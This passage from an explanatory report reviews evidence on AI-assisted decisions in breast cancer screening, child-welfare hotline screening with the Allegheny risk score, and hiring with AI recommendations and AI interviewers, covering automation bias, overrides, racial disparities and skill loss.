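The safety net is a version of asking for a first answer before giving advice, but the radiologist sees the AI's assessment only when it differs seriously from her own. This avoids most of the interruptions that advice on every case would cause.

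Eisemann and colleagues estimate that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recalls were slightly lower with AI support (37.4 against 38.3 per 1,000), but the difference was not significant.

These are estimates because nobody assigned examinations at random. Radiologists chose the software for each examination, and they could already see the normal tag when they chose. Some read the tagged examinations in the Vara viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, for practical reasons. The Vara viewer at first could not enlarge all four images together, and consensus conferences ran more smoothly when everyone had marked up the images in the same program.

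This left more of the suspicious examinations in the comparison group. The raw detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, a difference of only about 8%. The researchers changed their planned analysis to give more weight to examinations that could plausibly have ended up in either group, given who read them and whether they had the normal tag. More than half of the estimated benefit therefore comes from this correction. Several checks support it, including a placebo analysis that found almost no effect, as it should. But no correction can rule out other, unrecorded reasons for switching software.

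The evidence from the safety net depends less on the correction. Radiologists saw 2,233 warnings and changed their assessment after 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. That is about 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, close to the estimated gain of 1.0. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, which may be a slight overstatement because the other reader could have caught some of them.

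PRAIM also shows how the tool performed in ordinary use, with 119 radiologists, five makes of X-ray machine and software updates during the study. It cannot show how much work the AI saves, because two radiologists still read every examination and the researchers could measure reading times only in the Vara viewer. They calculated that if nobody had read the examinations tagged normal, readings would have fallen by 57% and detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI.

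### Was it the AI or the procedure?

Neither study varied the AI and the procedure separately, but parts of the Swedish result can be traced to one or the other.

The reduction in work comes almost entirely from the rule about who gets a second reader. Counting one reading per examination, a second for scores of 10 and two more for each consensus meeting gives a total within a few hundred of the 61,248 readings the researchers counted. The programme could change the size of the reduction by moving the threshold. If a fifth of examinations had gone to two readers, the reduction would have been about 38% instead of 44%.

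The AI made this rule safe. If a second reader finds 0.44 extra cancers per 1,000 women, as in the meta-analysis, a single reader without AI would have missed about 18 cancers among the first 40,000 women. The AI-supported procedure kept the second reader for the examinations that contained 85% of the cancers. It would have missed only about 3, assuming the extra cancers a second reader finds are distributed like the other cancers.

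But removing readers can't explain why detection went up. The extra cancers must have been found mainly because of the scores, the marks and the instruction to recall the riskiest 1%. A Spanish study that Hernström and colleagues discuss supports this. It kept two readers for every woman and gave them AI support. Detection rose about as much as in MASAI for women of the same age, but the number of readings did not fall. The researchers compared these women with earlier patients, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

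When radiologists see the AI's findings may also matter. In *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) tested an AI as an independent reader. Radiologists did not see its findings until the consensus discussion, and one radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists. Hernström and colleagues suggest that MASAI's larger gain may come from showing radiologists the AI's findings while they read, or from using different software, but we cannot separate these explanations by comparing the two studies.

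*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the version used in MASAI with a newer one on past Norwegian examinations. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one. Both gave it to about 45% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, the upgrade would therefore send a second reader more of the cancers that radiologists already find, but no more of those they miss.

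Practice may also have contributed. The AI-supported group's advantage was 20% in the interim analysis and 29% in the whole trial. The increase could be chance, but Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to work with the AI, partly because they found out what happened to the women they recalled. Most experiments on AI advice lack this kind of feedback.

Researchers could separate these effects by keeping the AI the same and randomly assigning examinations to several procedures, such as double reading with marks, single reading with marks, and single reading with the score hidden.

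### Cancers that might never have caused harm

Finding more cancers does not always benefit women, because some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused illness. Diagnosing these cancers is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to unnecessary treatment.

In MASAI, screening found 76 more cancers in the AI-supported group than in the control group, but the AI-supported group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. That leaves roughly 65 more diagnoses, although random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers to begin with. Some of the 65 are probably cancers that ordinary screening will find at a later round. Others may reflect overdiagnosis or chance. The results so far do not show how many cases each explanation accounts for.

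The rise in sensitivity does not rule out overdiagnosis either, because overdiagnosed cancers count as correct detections. If all 76 extra cancers had been harmless and interval cancers had not fallen, sensitivity would still have risen from 73.8% to about 78%.

The types of cancer found offer some reassurance about overdiagnosis, which is a particular concern for in situ cancers, those that have not spread into surrounding tissue. MASAI's AI-supported group had 23 more of these, but none of the increase was in the lowest grade of the main type, ductal carcinoma in situ. The other 53 extra cancers were invasive and mostly small. Less reassuringly, 33 of those 53 were of the lowest grade. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper, argues that the small invasive cancers suggest a genuine benefit rather than overdiagnosis. That interpretation is reasonable,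 but only later screening rounds can confirm it.

The concern is greater for PRAIM, where in situ cancers accounted for 0.6 of the 1.0 extra cancers per 1,000 women and the increase in invasive cancers was not statistically significant. Eisemann and colleagues expected to need two to three years of follow-up to learn whether finding these cancers prevents later ones.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Radiologists in MASAI did not simply accept the AI's ratings. They were instructed to recall the 1% of women the AI rated riskiest, but they recalled only 39% of them, and false alarms hardly increased.

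More worryingly, a radiologist might hurry through an examination because the AI has rated it low-risk, and in MASAI no second radiologist would read it. Screening found fewer invasive lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, in the AI-supported group (31 against 40). The difference may well be due to chance, and Hernström and colleagues cite a study that does not support the idea that the AI gives these cancers low scores. The lower number of interval cancers is also evidence against any large harm.

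PRAIM's figures contain a similar hint. Among examinations that the AI rated normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 with AI support (0.13 per 1,000) and 25 in 107,164 without it (0.23 per 1,000). They may have looked less carefully at examinations tagged normal, but they recalled these women at least as often with AI support as without it. The gap is a reason to investigate, but with so few cancers and no random assignment, it is not evidence of bias.

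### Skill loss

Radiologists could also become worse at reading without AI. Neither study tested for this, and there seems to be little direct evidence about radiologists. MASAI allows an indirect check because its radiologists also read the ordinary group's examinations. They found 5.1 cancers per 1,000 women in that group in the interim analysis and about 4.6 among the women who joined later. That is only about six fewer cancers than the earlier rate would predict, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These radiologists also kept practising without AI throughout the trial, which they would not do if a programme adopted AI for everyone.

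The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared examinations done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it. Doctors found precancerous growths in about 28% of patients before and 22% after. Differences between the patients could explain part of the drop, and searching for growths during a live procedure is a different task from reading a mammogram.

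Under the Swedish procedure, only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone, yet single reading covered over 90% of examinations. A programme that adopted the procedure permanently would need another way to give that experience to new radiologists, who would also have fewer chances to compare their judgements with a colleague's.

### Decisions about adoption in 2026

Gommers and colleagues write that programmes may consider introducing AI-supported screening, and Eisemann and colleagues call for urgent efforts to add it to screening guidelines. Some programmes had already begun using AI when Hernström and colleagues published in 2025.

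In November 2026, Britain's National Health Service began a trial called EDITH, which will invite nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites. At least one radiologist will still read every examination, according to Zhang (2026) in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. The health service will change its procedure only if AI-supported reading proves as safe and effective as the current one. In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

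EDITH may also provide some of the missing evidence on AI and procedure. The BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported plans to test five AI products. According to the trial's ISRCTN registry entry, the researchers will compare the cost of two human readers with that of two alternatives: replacing the second reader with AI, and using AI for triage. If some sites use the same product in both ways, the researchers could compare the two procedures directly.

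## Child-welfare call screening with a risk score

When somebody reports that parents may be neglecting a child, staff at a child-welfare hotline decide whether to send an investigator to the family. Since August 2016, staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have made this decision with the help of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that turns public records about a family into a risk score. Staff often overrule the score, and more often when it is wrong, largely because they can see the records behind it and hear what the caller says. The tool predicts something different from what staff are trying to judge, so it is hard to say whether staff or the model is more accurate.

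### From the call to the decision

Under Pennsylvania law, the county must investigate reports of physical or sexual abuse. It can investigate or dismiss the rest, which include neglect, truancy and parents' drug use and make up about four-fifths of the total. The score matters only for these discretionary reports. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, and Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, describe the procedure:

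1. A teacher, relative or other caller phones the hotline, and a call screener asks about the child and the household.
2. The screener looks up the family in the county's records, which cover matters such as earlier reports and criminal history.
3. She runs the tool and recommends for or against an investigation.
4. A supervisor reads the report, the recommendation and the score, and makes the final decision.

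Cheng and colleagues write that the screener makes her recommendation before she runs the tool. The order is less strict in practice. Kawakami and colleagues watched a screener switch to recommending an investigation after seeing a high score.

The first version of the tool contained two models. One estimated the chance that somebody would report the child again within two years if the county dismissed the report. The other estimated the chance that the child would enter foster care within two years if the county investigated. Each model gave every child in the report a score from 1 to 20, and staff saw only the highest score. For example, if one sibling scored 1 and 15 on the two models and the other scored 10 and 3, staff saw 15.

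A foster-care score of 18 or more produced a "mandatory screen-in", but this was only a default, and a supervisor could dismiss the report if she documented her reasons. Cheng and colleagues found that 29% of children in discretionary reports had such a score, and that supervisors overrode the default for 21% of them. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, put the override rate at 34%. The two teams used different scores, because Cheng and colleagues relied on ones recalculated after a software fault, but both found that overrides were common.

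The county introduced a second version of the tool in December 2018, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2019). It no longer predicts repeat reports or uses records of welfare benefits. At workers' request, it takes some account of the type of allegation. The county also added a default of dismissing low-risk reports, and supervisors can override this default too.

### What the score predicts

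The county has described what the score predicts in several ways. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) says it estimates the probability of safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal within two years. On its current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the county refers instead to the likelihood of harm within two years. These outcomes differ because a child can suffer harm that nobody discovers, or enter foster care after a conflict with parents that involved no abuse. Foster care is a recorded proxy for maltreatment, which the county cannot observe directly.

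Screeners mostly ask whether the child is safe now. Cheng and colleagues saw them check whether there was food in the house, whether the child felt unsafe and whether the carer was drunk or on drugs. In one case, a family scored 20 but the child was already in custody, so a caseworker saw no point in investigating. The score could have been an accurate prediction and still been irrelevant to the decision.

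The families at highest risk are also not always the ones an investigation would help most. Suppose the county can visit only one of two families. The first has a long history with the agency and a 40% chance of having a child removed, but investigators visited last month, and another visit would cut the risk of serious harm only from 20% to 19%. The second has a 10% chance of having a child removed, and a visit would cut the risk of serious harm from 8% to 3%. The score ranks the first family higher, although a visit would help the second more.

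The developers chose the two-year period to make staff consider long-term risk as well as immediate danger. Combining these judgements could be sensible, but Kawakami and colleagues found that staff did not know how they were supposed to do it. Some thought long-term predictions had no place in the decision. One staff member pointed out that only the agency can remove children, so its involvement makes removal more likely.

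*AI Mismatches* (2025) contrasts the screening tool with another of the county's models, which identifies families with newborns who might benefit from an offer of support. That model also predicts long-term risk, but its errors matter less than those at the hotline, where a wrong decision can lead to the unjust separation of a family or leave a child in serious danger.

### A fault that produced wrong scores

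For more than a year after the launch, a technical fault fed some wrong information into the model. For example, database queries returned zeros for families that had a relevant history. Most of the resulting errors were small, but some put families on the wrong side of the mandatory threshold. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and used the fault to test whether staff blindly followed the displayed score. Their data covered 11,802 reports on which staff had discretion.

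If staff had simply followed the displayed score, families with the same displayed score would have been equally likely to be investigated, whatever their correct score.

| Displayed score | Cases | Share sent for investigation |
|---|---|---|
| **Mandatory** | All | 66% |
| **Mandatory** | Only those flagged by mistake | 57% |
| **11–15** | Correct score was higher | Almost 60% |
| **11–15** | All others | About 30% |

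Staff were good at spotting scores that were too low, and investigators' findings support their decisions. In the 11–15 range, investigators opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. Staff were less good at spotting scores that were too high. Outside the highest range, they did not clearly correct for these scores, and 57% of the families flagged by mistake still faced an investigation.

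The tool seemed to influence staff. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its launch, but for families whose recalculated score was in the mandatory range, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%. The flag can't explain all of this increase, because staff investigated these families at about the same rate even when the fault had hidden their high scores. Staff may have learned which family histories the county took seriously, or something else may have changed, although De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign of a change in policy or in the calls.

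Staff most likely caught so many errors because they had access to the families' records. The fault corrupted the model's inputs but not the records, so a screener could look up a family's history and see that the score was implausible. The study is therefore good evidence that people can catch errors that contradict information in front of them, but weaker evidence about whether they can catch flaws in the model that such information doesn't reveal.

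De-Arteaga and colleagues also think it helped that staff had learned to read the records before the tool existed. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* supports this, reporting that less experienced workers made decisions that matched the scores more closely than did senior workers who had once worked without the scores. By the time Kawakami and colleagues visited the hotline, at least four of the nine screeners they met had never done the job without the tool. The protection that De-Arteaga and colleagues found could therefore weaken as experienced staff leave.

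### Racial disparity with and without the workers

Cheng and colleagues asked what would have happened if the county had relied on the tool's score alone. They assumed that the county would have investigated every child with a score of 15 or more, and compared this policy with staff's actual decisions between August 2016 and May 2018. The county later sent them corrected data, and they repeated the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). The first three columns below give the corrected results.

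| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap (points) | Gap in original analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Workers before the tool** | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 | 11.3 |
| **Workers with the tool** | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 | 9.0 |
| **Tool alone (hypothetical)** | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 | 20.0 |

The main finding still held after the correction. If the tool had decided alone, Black children would have been 1.36 times as likely as white children to face an investigation, compared with 1.16 times under the workers' decisions, which makes the gap more than twice as large. More children would also have been investigated in total, but that does not explain the larger gap.

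The corrected data give much less support to the idea that introducing the tool narrowed the gap, which fell by only 0.7 points. A smaller gap is also not necessarily fairer because, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, a difference in investigation rates could reflect a difference in children's needs.

In the original analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and workers with the tool for 46.5%. The corrected figures reversed the order, at 48.4% and 50.4%, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. They counted an investigation as right if somebody reported the child again within two months or the child entered foster care within two years, and a dismissal as right if neither happened. Workers were not trying to predict these events, and their decisions can change them, since an investigation may lead to a removal or prevent one.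 These figures therefore cannot show whether workers and the tool achieved synergy.

Workers apparently did not narrow the gap by treating race as a reason to investigate or dismiss. They disagreed with the tool in both directions for both groups, but they dismissed more Black children whose scores alone would have led to an investigation (22% of all Black children reported, compared with 18% of all white children reported). In interviews, workers said that the tool overestimated risk for families who use public services, because the county has no records of private therapy. Some also considered whether the people making reports were racially biased, and many discussed difficult cases with colleagues. These explanations are plausible, but Cheng and colleagues did the interviews in 2021, about three years after the last of the decisions they analysed.

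### What staff knew, and what made them agree

Kawakami and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors, and saw how much context the score leaves out. For example, staff overrode one high score that seemed to depend on the record of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. They investigated one low-scoring family because the caller described a worrying relative who was visiting. They also discounted repeated reports from separated parents who were using the hotline against each other, although each report can raise the score.

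Staff knew much less about the model. The county publishes detailed documentation, but it deliberately told staff little in case they manipulated the inputs to get the score they wanted. Their training covered how to run the tool, and the screen showed only a number or a mandatory message. So they experimented by betting on what the score would be, or by running the tool with and without a particular relative. Much of what they inferred was right, but some believed that every extra person in a report raises the score, although the model gives the number of children a negative weight. Secrecy didn't stop staff from testing the inputs, and it made them trust the tool less.

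Organisational pressure also affected reliance. An analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the mandatory default. Staff knew of no official limit but suspected that there was an acceptable rate, and some said they sometimes agreed with a high score against their own judgement. Supervisors also had to write an explanation for each override, which the designers intended to encourage reflection. Unlike the interruptions that Buçinca and colleagues tested, this requirement applied only when a supervisor rejected the default, so it made agreement the easier choice.

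The written explanations were also supposed to help improve the tool. Staff rarely received a useful reply, and some said the replies only defended the score. Several had stopped giving feedback.

The decision itself limits feedback on outcomes, as it does for a bank that refuses a loan. If the county dismisses a report, no investigator visits, and staff may learn of a mistake only when somebody calls again. After an investigation, the caseworker knows what she found but does not see the score that led to her visit. One supervisor said caseworkers had complained to her about investigations she had approved under pressure, and that she could not easily explain why she had sent them.

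The interviews covered only 13 participants in one office, so they cannot show how often pressure changed a decision, but they give examples of people relying on the score without trusting it.

### The county's case and the critics' case

The county argues that the records contain hundreds of items on each family, more than a screener can review systematically in the time she has. The tool summarises them the same way for everyone, and a person still decides. An ethical review commissioned for the project found the tool appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than earlier approaches.

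*Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) was the first evaluation of the tool's effects. According to Cheng and colleagues, it found that accuracy improved for children whom the county investigated but may have fallen slightly for those it did not. It also found that racial disparity in investigation rates fell, while disparity in accuracy may have grown.

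*Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024) summarises a second, more favourable evaluation by the same researchers. The researchers compared about 31,000 children from before the launch with about 20,000 from October 2019 to March 2021, adjusting for differences between the groups. Investigations had shifted from low-risk to high-risk children, and repeat reports and removals within six months had both fallen. Among children in abuse reports, which the county must investigate, repeat reports rose and removals fell by a smaller, statistically insignificant amount.

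This pattern is encouraging, but the tool is only one possible cause. The periods were years apart, the later one included the pandemic, and the county had changed other policies too. One fall in removals was significant and the other was not, but this does not establish that the two falls differed. The evaluators estimated that the racial gap shrank by 32% in investigations, which was not significant, and by 92% in case openings, which was significant. A 2023 study by Rittenhouse and colleagues found a significant 46% reduction in the investigation gap. Stapleton and colleagues' comparison showed a small change, but it used different methods and periods, so it does not refute these estimates.

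Critics also object to the data, because public records contain the most information about people who depend on public services, and a model built on them may subject poor families to more scrutiny. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the tool's creators reply that using such data may be justified because it improves accuracy. Gerchick and colleagues responded in 2023 that this choice involves a value judgement that others could reasonably dispute. The county has also pointed out that, in the first version, receiving benefits lowered the score for 45% of families. The second version dropped benefits data but still uses criminal and behavioural-health records.

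Better accuracy at predicting foster care cannot settle this dispute if poverty itself influences who enters foster care. Cheng and colleagues cite work by the developers suggesting that children with higher scores under the second version have more hospital admissions for injuries. This is better evidence that the score reflects real danger, because the agency does not decide who gets injured, but it does not show which families would benefit from an investigation.

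The tool's treatment of disability is also disputed. According to *Incident 502*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, the American Civil Liberties Union found that households with disabled residents received higher scores. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* mentions reports that the tool's use of disability information has come under legal scrutiny. No outcome of that scrutiny seems to be public, and the county still describes the tool as part of its screening process.

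### A trial with no mandatory default

The best evidence that such a score can help children comes from a randomised trial in a Colorado county. The trial, reported in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), covered 4,681 cases, and teams could consult a similar tool in only some of them. The process differed from Allegheny County's in several ways.

| | Allegheny County | Colorado trial |
|---|---|---|
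| **Who decides** | A screener recommends and a supervisor decides | A team of about five discusses the report |
| **Use of the score** | A routine part of each discretionary report | Voluntary; teams consulted it in at least 73% of decisions |
| **Highest scores** | Investigation by default, unless a supervisor overrides it | No default |
| **Knowledge of the inputs** | Little, according to Kawakami and colleagues | Clear, according to Grimon and Mills |

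Children whose teams had access to the tool had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the overall rate of investigation did not change and teams did not investigate more children with high scores. Their notes suggest that the score instead led them to pay more attention to information it did not include, such as recent changes in a family's circumstances. This is the intended effect of dividing work between a model and people with contextual information.

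The trial provides stronger evidence of augmentation than of synergy. It had no group in which the tool alone decided cases, so Grimon and Mills had to estimate how the tool would have performed. They conclude that workers with the tool probably did better than the tool alone would have, and that a mandatory threshold would not have improved results. The trial was preregistered, but two of the Allegheny tool's developers led the research programme it was part of, so an independent replication would be useful. The reductions in disparities in harm were not statistically significant by the usual standard, and only 4% of the children were Black.

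*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) found fewer signs that scores influenced decisions in another Colorado county, Douglas. It analysed transcripts of meetings that covered 207 reports, some of them discussed with a score. Teams mostly ignored middling scores, as staff in Allegheny County did, and changed a decision because of a high score only twice. Counting changed decisions could miss the effect that Grimon and Mills describe, in which the score changes what a team discusses before it decides. The wider trial in Douglas County was too small and too disrupted by covid-19 to detect whether children were better off.

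### Adoption and withdrawal elsewhere

According to a 2021 ACLU survey cited in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), 26 states had considered using predictive analytics for child welfare. Allegheny County has since advised other jurisdictions on whether and how to use such tools.

Illinois and Los Angeles County dropped privately developed risk-scoring tools after brief trials because of high error rates and secrecy about how the tools worked. By 2022, however, Los Angeles County was introducing a new model from the team that built Allegheny County's. Oregon dropped its tool that year amid concern about bias.

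## Hiring with AI recommendations and AI interviews

Employers can share a hiring decision with AI in two ways. The AI can recommend an applicant and a recruiter can review the recommendation, or the AI can do a separate part of the work, such as the interview, and leave the whole judgement to the recruiter. In an experiment on the first arrangement, professionals did not correct an AI that favoured men, even though the researchers had warned them about it. In a field experiment on the second, recruiters made 12% more job offers when an AI had done the interviews, and the people they hired were just as likely to stay for a month. The two experiments measured different outcomes, so their results can't be compared directly.

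### Reviewing advice from a fair or a biased AI

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested the first arrangement in Italy and Germany in 2023. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describe three steps:

1. Members of the public acted as applicants. All 528 spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, which stood in for job performance. They also received a loan that tripled in value, and chose how much to pay back.
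2. The researchers used the results to train AI models that graded applicants. A "fair" version used age, education, income and an interview score from a questionnaire on motivation and self-confidence. A "generic" version also used gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.
3. Another 1,411 people, who worked in human resources or banking, each chose between the applicants in 12 pairs. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair version and a third had the generic one. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

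Professionals with an AI saw its grades for each applicant, both overall and for each characteristic. The researchers also told them whether the AI took account of gender and nationality, and warned those with the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Few reviewers in real companies would get such a clear warning.

The professionals were equally likely to follow the fair and the generic versions of the AI. Without the AI, they tended to favour women. With the fair AI this tendency disappeared, and with the generic AI they favoured men instead. The fair AI did not reduce bias about nationality.

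The switch to favouring men is surprising because the professionals mostly ignored the AI. Even when it rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. But a weak influence can still change the overall result if it is always in the same direction, because the reviewers' individual preferences partly cancel out.

The reviewers probably weakened the AI's bias, since copying its choices would have favoured men more. But they resisted the fair AI just as much, so they were not specifically rejecting discriminatory advice. EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. That fits the result on nationality, where people reintroduced a bias that the fair AI had left out.

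The professionals also had a financial reason to follow the biased version. The researchers estimated that it was right about 91% of the time and the fair one 85%, and that most people would have earned more by following either completely than they did by making their own choices. An employer faces the same conflict if a discriminatory model better predicts whatever the employer measures.

The experiment made oversight hard by giving reviewers only the same six facts about each applicant that the generic AI saw, which left them nothing to check a grade against. Child-welfare staff, by contrast, caught many wrong scores because they could look up the family's records. The results are therefore better evidence of whether people will correct an AI's values than of whether they can catch its factual errors.

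### What the reviewers thought their job was

The researchers then interviewed 13 of the professionals and held workshops with them. The participants distinguished between their own biases, their organisation's and society's, but saw their role as representing their employer and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. If the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first.

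Thirteen volunteers can't show how common this attitude is, but it is a serious problem for any rule that relies on reviewers to prevent discrimination. A reviewer who takes her standards from her employer will not correct a bias the employer seems to accept. Participants also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether the resulting decisions were right.

Both are parts of the collaboration process that an employer can change without altering the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues also recommend reviewing the overrides. For example, a company could record every recommendation its recruiters reject and check whether the rejections consistently favour one group.

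### Does better AI make recruiters careless?

Most of the professionals in the Commission's experiment would have earned more by following the AI more often. The opposite worry is that people stop paying attention as AI improves. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua models how this could make joint decisions worse.

Suppose a recruiter always makes the right decision when she checks an application thoroughly, but thinks checking is worth the effort only if the AI has more than a 20% chance of being wrong. If the AI is right 75% of the time, she checks every application and makes no mistakes. If the AI improves to 85%, she stops checking and follows its recommendations, so 15% of her decisions are wrong.

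To test this idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters to assess 44 job applications each and pick candidates with strong maths skills for a software job. He built the applications from an international survey of adults that included a maths test, so he knew which candidates had strong maths skills. He also told recruiters how accurate their AI was. The first 12 applications were for practice, and the table covers the other 32.

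| | No AI | AI right 75% of the time | AI right 85% of the time | AI almost always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Followed the AI** | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| **Correct decisions** | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |
| **Score that also counts confidence (1–10)** | 7.1 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 7.8 |
| **Seconds per application** | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |

Dell'Acqua concludes that organisations may get better joint results from a lower-quality AI, but the evidence for this is weak. Recruiters with the 75%-accurate AI did better than those with the 85%-accurate AI on the score that took confidence into account, but the difference was only borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls). The two groups did not differ significantly on plain accuracy (p ≈ 0.5).

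The difference in time is much clearer. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long on each application as those with no AI, while those with the weaker AI spent ten seconds longer. This doesn't quite show that the stronger AI made recruiters less attentive.

The model also assumes that a recruiter who makes an effort is always right, when unaided recruiters were right only 72% of the time. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the 85% AI would have done far better alone than it did with recruiters. The figures in the table imply that, in every 100 applications, they corrected about 8 of its wrong recommendations and overrode about 18 of its right ones. If anything, they relied on it too little. (The same arithmetic implies that the other group caught about 24 of the weaker AI's 25 errors, which is hard to believe, so the figures for following the AI need some caution.)

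Collins also notes that recruiters read different descriptions of the two systems. The better AI was described as performing "very well" and making "a few" mistakes, the weaker one as performing "well" and making "some". This wording could have caused the extra care. If so, an employer could keep the better AI and describe it more modestly. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate but is more optimistic about the difference in effort.

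The experiment has remained influential despite these problems. The HBS AI Institute, where Dell'Acqua is a researcher, has since cited it as an example of its foundational research. A replication that varied the AI's accuracy and its description separately would show which matters.

### An AI interviews and a recruiter decides

The professionals in the Commission's experiment were least willing to let AI draw soft, implicit information out of applicants. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports a field experiment with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company in the Philippines that has given an AI much of that job. PSG recruits entry-level customer service staff for large American and European companies.

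The company received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025, of which 67,056 were eligible. It randomly assigned 40,103 of these to an AI interviewer and 13,557 to a human one, and let the other 13,396 applicants choose. The process then had three steps:

1. The AI or a recruiter interviewed the applicant, usually by phone. Both followed the same guide, which covered up to 14 topics, and could ask follow-up questions. The AI disclosed at the start that it was an AI and that a person would make the decision.
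2. The applicant took a standard test of English and analytical skills.
3. A recruiter reviewed the interview and the test scores, and decided whether to make an offer.

The AI did not recommend a decision, so the recruiter had no verdict to follow or override.

| Share of applications that led to | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A job offer** | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
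| **A start in the job** | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
| **At least a month in the job** | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

All three differences were highly significant. They would have surprised the company's recruiters, of whom 48% predicted lower retention after AI interviews and only 13% predicted higher retention.

The retention figure rose only because recruiters made more offers and more of the people who received them started work. Among those who started, about 82% were still there a month later in both groups.

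The most likely explanation for the additional offers is that recruiters recognised some suitable applicants whom they would have rejected after a human interview. Recruiters could instead have lowered their standards, but then the extra recruits should have dropped out more often, and they didn't. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report no decline in the productivity of the workers hired.

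When applicants could choose their interviewer, 78% chose the AI, perhaps partly because it was available at any hour. They had slightly lower test scores than those who chose a person, so an employer that offers a choice should expect the two groups to differ. Only 14% of those invited completed a survey about the interviews. Respondents rated the two kinds of interview about equally overall but found the AI less natural, and fewer reported gender discrimination after an AI interview (3.3%) than after a human one (6.0%). The AI also had problems that a human interviewer would not have. Five percent of applicants refused to continue with it, and technical faults affected another 7% of interviews.

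### Why a standard interview could improve a human decision

An interview score depends partly on the applicant and partly on the interviewer. Suppose scores vary for three equally important reasons: how suitable applicants are, how well they happen to do on the day, and which recruiter they get. Suitability then accounts for only a third of the variation. If every applicant gets the same interviewer, differences between recruiters no longer affect the scores, and suitability accounts for half. This gives the person making the decision better evidence, even without any advice.

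Jabarian and Henkel offer an explanation of this kind in their revised paper. They use the term "controlled variance" to mean that the AI's interviews were more consistent but still responded to what each applicant said. The AI covered at least ten topics in 50% of its interviews, compared with 25% for recruiters, partly because recruiters more often ended an interview early when an applicant seemed unsuitable. Ending early saves time, but the interviewer has then in effect made the decision before the review.

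Recruiters scored the AI's interviews slightly higher than their own (2.01 against 1.90, out of 3), but put less weight on those scores and more on the language test. With other factors held constant, an interview score one standard deviation higher raised the chance of an offer by about 10 percentage points after a human interview and 7 after an AI one. Radiologists similarly underweighted AI predictions, but giving an interview less weight may be reasonable for a recruiter who did not take part in it.

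The experiment changed both who interviewed the applicant, a recruiter or an AI, and whether the recruiter who judged the interview had also conducted it. Some of the improvement could come from having someone other than the interviewer judge the interview. An employer could do this without AI by having one recruiter interview and another decide, but the experiment had no such group.

Jabarian and Henkel's experiment tested a division of labour between AI and people, in which people made every hiring decision. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* presents it as a comparison between the two. The distinction matters for the wider question of whether to redesign the AI or the process.

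Standardisation also has a risk, because a badly worded question from an AI affects every applicant, whereas one from a recruiter affects only the applicants she interviews. Similarly, if the AI has difficulty with a particular accent, this affects every applicant who has that accent.

### What the setting limits

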